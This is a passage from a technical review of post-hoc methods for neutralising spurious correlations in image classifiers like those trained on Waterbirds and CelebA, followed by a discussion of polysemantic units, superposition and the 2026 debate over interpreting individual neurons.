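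*NeuronTune* matches DFR without group labels, which is still a useful result. When Zheng and colleagues chose models by worst-class accuracy, which doesn't need group labels, AFR's result on CelebA fell from 82.0% to 68.7%, while *NeuronTune*'s barely changed.

Ghaznavi et al. (2025), in *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations*, avoid the need for group labels without removing any units. They use the network's losses to build a more balanced dataset, then retrain the head. They also choose the model without group labels, by its accuracy on artificially created subsets with different correlations, and describe the results as competitive.

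### Removing connections instead of units

*NeuronTune* removes a flagged unit for every class, even if it is useful for some of them. *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025) introduces EvA, which avoids this by evaluating each unit separately for each class and erasing individual connections to the head. A unit that responds to flowers could then lose its connection to "monarch butterfly" but keep its connection to "daisy".

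He and colleagues report a relative gain of 4.8% over earlier methods on Waterbirds when they had no information about the spurious attribute, using about a millionth of the computation. If an earlier method scored 87%, that would be a gain of about 4.2 percentage points.

With only two classes, removing just one of a unit's two connections may not switch it off. The prediction depends on the difference between the two class scores, so each unit affects it only through the difference between its two weights. If a method erases the weight towards "waterbird" but retrains the weight towards "landbird" freely, the remaining weight can reproduce any earlier difference, and the head could return to its old predictions, as with partial suppression.

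### Changing a single weight

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) changes one weight in the head and leaves the rest of the network as it is.

1. Make a copy of the network and train its last layer to recognise the spurious attribute, such as water or land.
2. Find the connection in the copy that matters most for recognising the attribute, using a score that combines activations and gradients.
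3. Change the corresponding weight in the original network.

If $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights for a class and $w_j$ is the weight to change, the full edit replaces $w_j$ with

$$f(w_j) = -\frac{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}$$

This makes the class's boundary perpendicular to its old position. The full edit is usually too strong, so Hakemi and colleagues mix the edited weights with the original ones, using $r\,f(w_j) + (1-r)\,w_j$ with $r$ between 0 and 1. The best $r$ was about 0.13 on Waterbirds and 0.65 on CelebA.

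Changing one weight raised worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. The formula suggests why one weight can have such a large effect even if many units respond to the background. Suppose the squared weights add up to 1 and $w_j$ is 0.1. The full edit would change $w_j$ to −19.9, and with $r = 0.13$ it becomes −2.5. The edit therefore reverses the unit's influence and makes it much stronger, rather than switching the unit off. This reversed influence can cancel the contributions of many other units that respond to the same background.

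This also explains why too large an $r$ does harm. Hakemi and colleagues found that when $r$ exceeded its best value, a different group had the lowest accuracy. They found that value by measuring worst-group accuracy as they varied $r$, which requires group labels, even though they describe the method as working without them.

The user must also know the spurious attribute and have data to train the copy. For CelebA, Hakemi and colleagues used gender labels for all 202,599 images, including the test images. They used these labels only to find the weight, so the effect on the result may be small, but a separate set of images would have been better.

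### Pruning critical units

Switching off the units that You et al. call critical neurons does not repair the network. With the three largest by weight set to zero, test accuracy on waterbirds on land changed by 0.3 percentage points. Training accuracy on the same group changed by 10.7 points, but that is only six of 56 images, so it is weak evidence that the units memorise them.

To improve the network, the researchers retrained all of it alongside a copy with the top 0.01% of units removed. The training encouraged the two networks to produce similar features for the same image. The table gives worst-group accuracies for the better of the two ways of choosing units.

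| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Training with a pruned copy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0 | 57.8 |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7 | 76.5 |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2 | 56.7 |

These gains depend heavily on other choices. With a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, replacing the squared-error loss with cross-entropy reduced the result from 80.9% to 71.3%. Stopping after 10 epochs instead of 20 gave 55.0%, below the result of ordinary training. You et al. also selected the model by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which required group labels. Because the extra training changes the whole network, the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of pruning the units.

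### Muting features without retraining

Ahsan and colleagues keep the original head and switch off features of a sparse autoencoder, which then converts its remaining features back into ordinary activations. They argue that switching off the network's own units would reduce performance "catastrophically", because most units carry both core and spurious information. They cite earlier work for this claim but do not measure it.

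Zheng and colleagues' results show that suppressing raw units need not be catastrophic if the head can adapt. An unchanged head is more vulnerable, partly because setting units to zero can shift its scores toward one class. Suppose the flagged units together add 2.0 on average to the waterbird score relative to the landbird score. Setting them to zero removes this 2.0, so the network will call too many birds landbirds. Replacing each activation with its average would prevent this shift but would still remove any core information in the units.

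Muting 1% of the autoencoder features worked well for ResNet-50. The table gives accuracies with 25 labelled images per group.

| Network and dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, features muted | Worst group, DFR | Average, original | Average, features muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 82.7 | 90.8 |
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 71.6 | 83.0 |
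| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 66.8 | 70.5 |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 74.2 | 78.5 |

Average accuracy rose along with worst-group accuracy because every group has the same weight in these test sets. DFR did better than muting for AlexNet on Waterbirds, and it benefited more from extra labels. With 200 labelled images per group, DFR improved from 20.6% to 73.0% for ResNet-50 on ISIC, close to the 74.8% for muting. Each test group has only 100 images, so a difference of a few points means little.

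For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy stayed roughly level until Ahsan and colleagues had muted more than 70% of the features. They see this as an advantage because the exact percentage hardly matters. The result also means most features are unnecessary for telling the birds apart. If the same is true of raw units, a method could suppress a large part of the layer without reducing accuracy much, whether or not those units carried a spurious attribute.

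### Shortcuts in earlier layers

All methods that change only the head depend on what the feature extractor has learned. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied where a network acquires a shortcut. They divided networks into six blocks, the last being the head. They trained some blocks on skewed data, where the spurious attribute nearly always matched the class, and others on clean data, where the two were unrelated. They then measured errors on clean test images.

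No single block accounted for the whole shortcut in any of the networks. On small photographs with a misleading watermark, for example, training only one block of a ResNet-18 on clean data removed at most 66% of the extra errors. The blocks' contributions also did not simply add up, because each block adapts to the ones around it.

The head still had a large effect. A ResNet-18 trained on skewed data misclassified 18.2% of the clean Waterbirds test images, compared with 2.1% when trained on clean data. Keeping the feature extractor from the skewed training but training the head on clean data removed about 67% of the extra errors, which implies an error rate of about 7.5%. On CelebA, the same change removed about 80% of the extra errors.

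Tsoy and Konstantinov also tried the reverse, training the head on skewed data and the other blocks on clean data. On Waterbirds, this removed almost all of the extra errors, so the head relied on the background mainly when the feature extractor had made it easy to use.

These experiments compare whole layers, so a few units within a layer could still be responsible for most of the shortcut. But the results suggest a limit for repairs like *NeuronTune*. Even when the head was trained on clean data, about a third of the extra errors on Waterbirds remained, and removing those would require changing the feature extractor.

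## Whether one unit stands for one concept

*NeuronTune* switches off whole units, although Zheng and colleagues describe a typical unit as a mixture of core and spurious attributes. They consider the two too hard to separate inside a deep network, so they instead suppress the units associated with errors. If most units are mixed, suppressing one also removes information about the bird, and the name "water unit" describes only part of what the unit responds to.

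### A background that spans two units

Suppose the last layer of a network has two units. Both are more active for waterbirds than for landbirds. A water background raises the activation of unit 1 and lowers that of unit 2. In the invented figures below, the head computes $a_1 - 0.5\,a_2 - 1$ and predicts "waterbird" if the result is positive.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Head's score | Sum of units | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
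|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Waterbird on land | 2 | 4 | −1 | 6 | −2 |
| Landbird on water | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

The head misclassifies both minority groups, even though the activations contain enough information to classify them correctly. The sum of the units depends only on the bird, and their difference depends only on the background. On a graph with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical axis, moving a bird from land to water shifts its point two steps right and two steps down. The background is therefore a diagonal direction that matches neither unit's axis.

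Setting either unit to zero therefore removes some of the information about the bird's shape. Without unit 2, a waterbird on land and a landbird on water both give unit 1 an activation of 2, so no head can distinguish them. Without unit 1, the same problem occurs for a waterbird on water and a landbird on land.

Removing the diagonal direction works much better. Let $u = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ be the background direction with length one, and replace each pair of activations $a$ with

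$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

This replaces each activation with the average of the two, so every waterbird becomes (3, 3) and every landbird becomes (1, 1). The original head then classifies all four kinds of image correctly without retraining.

A ResNet-50 could spread the background much more thinly over its 2,048 units. If the background direction were unrelated to the axes, the unit closest to it would typically have a coefficient of about 0.08 and account for less than 1% of the direction's squared length. At the other extreme, a single unit would represent the background and nothing else.

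### Three claims about a unit

Someone who calls unit 1 a water unit might mean that it responds to water, that it responds to nothing else, or that the network's decisions depend on it, and each claim needs different evidence.

One can test whether a unit responds to water by comparing its activations on different backgrounds within a class, or by pasting the same bird onto both backgrounds. Within each class, every image on water activates unit 1 more than every image on land does, so its AUC for water is 1.

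To show that a unit responds only to the background, one has to hold the background fixed and change other things, on varied images and over the unit's whole range of activations. Unit 1 fails this test because replacing a landbird with a waterbird raises its activation by 2, as much as replacing land with water does. If the four groups are equally large, bird shape and background each explain half of its variance. One counterexample refutes the claim that a unit responds only to the background, but no experiment can fully establish it, because some attributes always remain untested. Top images and heatmaps mainly show what a unit responds to strongly, so they can easily miss attributes that it responds to weakly.

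To test whether the output depends on a unit, we have to change the unit and measure the output, and the kind of change matters. For a waterbird on land, setting unit 1 to zero lowers the head's score from −1 to −3. This makes the error worse because it removes evidence of the bird's shape. To isolate the background's effect, we can give unit 1 the activation it would have for the same bird on water, which is 4, and leave unit 2 unchanged. The score rises to 1, which corrects the prediction. The same swap on unit 2 alone raises the score from −1 to 0. The background therefore shifts the score by three points, two through unit 1 and one through unit 2.

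### Polysemantic units and superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says the most famous example is a unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. ImageNet classifiers also have such units. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 last-layer units for 1,000 classes, and that earlier annotators had marked some units as core or spurious for several classes whose images look quite different. These units are harder to name than the flower unit described earlier, which responds to flowers in every class.

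Superposition is a proposed explanation in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two units that hold five concepts and describes a small network that Anthropic researchers trained to store 400 features in 30 units.

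With two units, we can assign five concepts to directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A concept's reading is the dot product of the activations and its direction. If one concept is present with strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the other two are −0.81. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore identifies the concept that is present.

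If two concepts that are not neighbours are present together, each reads only 0.19, while the absent concept between them reads 0.62. The network would misidentify the pair, so this kind of storage works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

Switching off a unit is a bad way to remove a concept from such a network. If one concept lies along the first unit's axis, setting the second unit to zero groups the other four concepts into two pairs, and the two concepts in each pair become indistinguishable.

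It is unclear how far this applies to Waterbirds. Every image contains both a bird and a background, so bird shape and background are poor candidates for sharing units in this way. A network with 2,048 units and only two classes also has little need for concepts to share units, although its units were first trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Explanations that change with the dataset

A unit can also seem to have different meanings on different datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, chose units in BERT's final layer and read the sentences that activated them most. In one collection, unit 221 appeared to respond to song titles. In 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, its top sentences had nothing to do with song titles, and its top sentences in a collection of books suggested yet another interpretation.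 *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports that the units in this experiment averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest distinguishing directions that track a concept within one dataset from directions that track it in every dataset. The two-unit network shows how a label for unit 1 can be right for one dataset but not for all of them. A researcher who had only photographs of waterbirds would see the unit change with the background and call it a water detector, while a researcher who had only photographs taken in forests would see it change with the bird and call it a waterbird detector.

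*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that units which predict a particular next word should be less prone to this problem, and that using varied text also helps. It acknowledges that the problem could remain if a unit's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

The identification data for Waterbirds contain only a few kinds of background, so a unit that responds to blue or to horizontal lines would look like a water detector. On other photographs, it might respond to a clear sky or a motorway. The unit would be no less harmful on Waterbirds, but a user would need images from other sources to learn how the classifier behaves outside that dataset.

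### The rotation test

If concepts lay in arbitrary directions, a single unit would be no more meaningful than a random mixture of units, which is what earlier researchers had found. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this again on image classifiers in *Network Dissection*, using photographs in which people had outlined or labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes.

1. For each unit, find the cut-off that only 0.5% of the values in its activation grids exceed.
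2. Enlarge each grid to the size of the picture and mark the area above the cut-off.
3. Compare the marked area with the outlines of each of about 1,200 concepts. The score is the area that both cover, divided by the area that at least one covers, totalled over all images.
4. Call the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04.
5. Count how many different concepts have a detector.

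Network Dissection counted how many concepts had a detector among the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. It then multiplied the activations by a random rotation matrix $Q$, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256, and counted again. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

The rotation removes no information, since the next layer can undo it. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the team also retrained AlexNet's later layers on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it, so a network can classify about as well with units that match far fewer concepts. Rotation also reduced the number of detectors in networks trained on ImageNet and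 on a larger collection of places.

The original axes are probably special because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. Rotating before a ReLU gives a different result from rotating after it, so training can favor some axes over others. The units that *NeuronTune* scores in a ResNet-50 also come directly after a ReLU, so there is some reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random mixtures of units.

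However, the test does little to show whether a unit responds to only one thing. A score of 0.04 is a very small overlap, and Bau and colleagues kept only the best label for each unit, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars would count as a detector for one of them. They also counted all kinds of concepts together. Shape and background nearly always agree in the Waterbirds training images, so a network that combines them in one unit hurts its performance on those images very little, and training puts less pressure on it to separate them than to separate, say, lamps and horses.

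The longer study also found a case where top images were misleading. The images that most activated one rotated mixture consistently showed heads, but across the whole dataset the mixture matched heads less well than an individual unit did.

### Principal components for each class

Neuhaus and colleagues do not assume that a spurious feature has its own unit, and look instead for directions in which the images of a class differ. They first multiply each activation by its weight towards class $k$, which gives a list of contributions:

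$$\psi_k(x) = \big(w_{k,1}a_1(x),\; w_{k,2}a_2(x),\; \dots\big)$$

They subtract the average list for the class, $\bar\psi_k$, and apply principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction $v_1$ along which the lists vary most, then the direction $v_2$ at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The contribution of component $l$ to the class score is

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_i v_{l,i}\Big)\; v_l \cdot \big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$$

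Adding up these contributions and a constant gives exactly the original class score.

In the two-unit network, the weights are 1 and −0.5, so the contributions are (4, −1) for a waterbird on water and (2, −2) for one on land. With equal numbers of each, the average is (3, −1.5), and the two kinds of image differ from it by (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). All the variation lies along one direction, roughly (0.89, 0.45). Variation along this direction adds 1.5 to the score on water and subtracts 1.5 on land, which accounts for the whole three-point effect of the background. Finding the direction requires no group labels, but somebody would still have to look at the images to discover that it stands for water.

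Real classes vary in many ways at once. For each ImageNet class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components (combinations of units) with the most variance and inspected the ten whose generated pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. For hummingbirds, one component picked out the bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training images. Another picked out a further 15% that show part of a feeder.

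They also computed five components per class in the network used in the earlier single-unit studies. These components revealed more spurious features than the five most important units did, judged by those studies' looser criteria. The top units for a class often respond to similar images, whereas orthogonal components tend to respond to different ones.

The classifier's decisions also depended on the components. Subtracting the positive contributions of the spurious components made an adversarially trained ResNet-50 better at distinguishing real class members from images that contained only the spurious cue (mean AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.76). Its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

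PCA can miss a cue that never varies within a class. If every training waterbird were on water, the background would add no variance, though a water unit might still rank high by its average contribution. PCA components are also orthogonal, but concepts need not be, so a component may combine several concepts or capture only part of one.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders avoid the right-angle restriction and can find more features than there are units. An encoder converts the activations $a$ into a longer list of features $f$, and a decoder converts the features back:

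$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = Df + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training keeps $\hat a$ close to $a$ while allowing only a few features to be active at once. The example of five concepts in two units shows why this can work. Suppose each feature's weights are twice its concept's direction, and its constant is −1. When only one concept is present, its feature has the value 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The neighbouring features would have the value 2 × 0.31 − 1 = −0.38, and the remaining two would be lower still, so the ReLU sets all four to zero. Each concept has its own feature, and switching one off leaves the others intact.

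Anthropic researchers made an influential case for this approach to language models in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They expected it to help people monitor and steer models, and thought the main remaining obstacle was engineering.

The reconstruction is approximate, though, and what it misses may matter. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, add that autoencoders may divide one concept among several features, or leave gaps in a general feature where a more specific one takes over, so a feature can be polysemantic too.

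### The debate in 2026

In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on interpreting individual units too early. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to popularise the idea of superposition through work on InceptionV1, an image classifier in which almost none of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. That October, Cammarata reported that 99% to 100% of those units became easy to interpret after architectural improvements, with no change to the network's size or training data.

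Cammarata also trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes. The units in the small versions covered broader categories. For example, one unit might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a separate unit for each kind. This result counts against the idea that networks store unrelated concepts together when they run out of units, because the small versions should then have had many units that mixed unrelated concepts.

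This is the most relevant evidence for image classifiers, but it does not show that units separate core attributes from spurious ones. A unit that responds to ducks on water would be easy to interpret, and most people would say it stands for one concept, but it would still mix the shape of the bird with the background. Cammarata mainly argues that the things that share a unit are usually related. In a skewed dataset, the spurious attribute and the class are related by construction.

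The other findings concern language models. A neuron's pole is one sign of its activation, positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These estimates come from preliminary checks and depend on how one treats weak activations. For instance, one unit responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it stands for one concept or several depends partly on how one defines a concept.

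Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well short descriptions predict what units do in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a unit's description, a second model could tell text that activates the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to the unit. In a harder test, they replaced a unit's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored after switching the unit off. They concede that some units are polysemantic.

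The descriptions work best for extreme activations (for positive activations, the top 3%), which also have most of the influence on the model. Similar descriptions of an image classifier's units might therefore fail to explain the units' spuriousness scores, just as top images can fail to.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a unit adds to the model's output. They read each unit's contribution with the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Units contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases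 they sampled.

In an image classifier, a last-layer unit's contribution is even easier to read, but with two classes it can only be towards "waterbird" or "landbird". Units that respond to feathers and units that respond to lakes both push towards "waterbird", so we cannot tell a core unit from a spurious one by its effect on the output.

Arora and colleagues provided evidence about dependence. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb form, "have", to "has". For a chosen set of units $C$, they replaced the activations of all the other units they were comparing with averages and computed

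$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the preference for the correct form, $m(\text{all})$ is its value in the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value with every unit averaged out. A faithfulness of 1 means that the chosen units are enough to preserve the preference. About 200 units came close to this, and averaging them out removed nearly all of the preference. The same number of sparse autoencoder features did no better. The result shows that a small set of units can control a decision, but it does not depend on any one of the 200 having a single meaning.

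### Objections to the new evidence

Part of the case for units is sparsity, which means that only a few units matter at a time. Tigges and colleagues' model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many subnetworks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those subnetworks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai tested 23 language models of different sizes, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In families of ordinary models, larger models needed more units for each token, though these were a smaller share of their total units.

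| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. inneratom-ai also notes that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one subnetwork that processes every token. When that subnetwork is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active units instead of 7.8%.

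These numbers weaken the claim that only a few units matter, but they do not measure what the units represent. A model could use 286,000 units for a token even if each unit stood for one concept. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate directly.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects on other grounds. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which texts researchers use to explain its units. This is close to the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

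The kind of unit may also matter. The recent studies of language models examined units inside the model's processing blocks, directly after a nonlinear step. Each block then adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping directions in the residual stream, where there is more need to save space, but not in the units inside the blocks. Consistent with this, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units when they used activations inside the blocks than when they used the blocks' outputs.

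The last-layer units of a ResNet-50 partly resemble both the residual stream and the MLP neurons of a language model. Each block adds its output to its input, as in the residual stream, and then applies a nonlinear function (ReLU) to the sum, as in MLP neurons. Findings about language models are therefore an uncertain guide to the units that *NeuronTune* scores.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual units to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can combine many units. The same comparison would be useful for image classifiers.

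For Waterbirds, the background direction lists each unit's difference in mean activation between the two backgrounds within a class. The shape direction lists each unit's difference between the two classes on the same background. In the two-unit network, these directions are (2, −2) and (2, 2), so both units contribute equally to each. If a few of a ResNet-50's 2,048 units dominated the background direction and contributed almost nothing to the shape direction, switching them off would remove the background information with little effect on the information about the bird.
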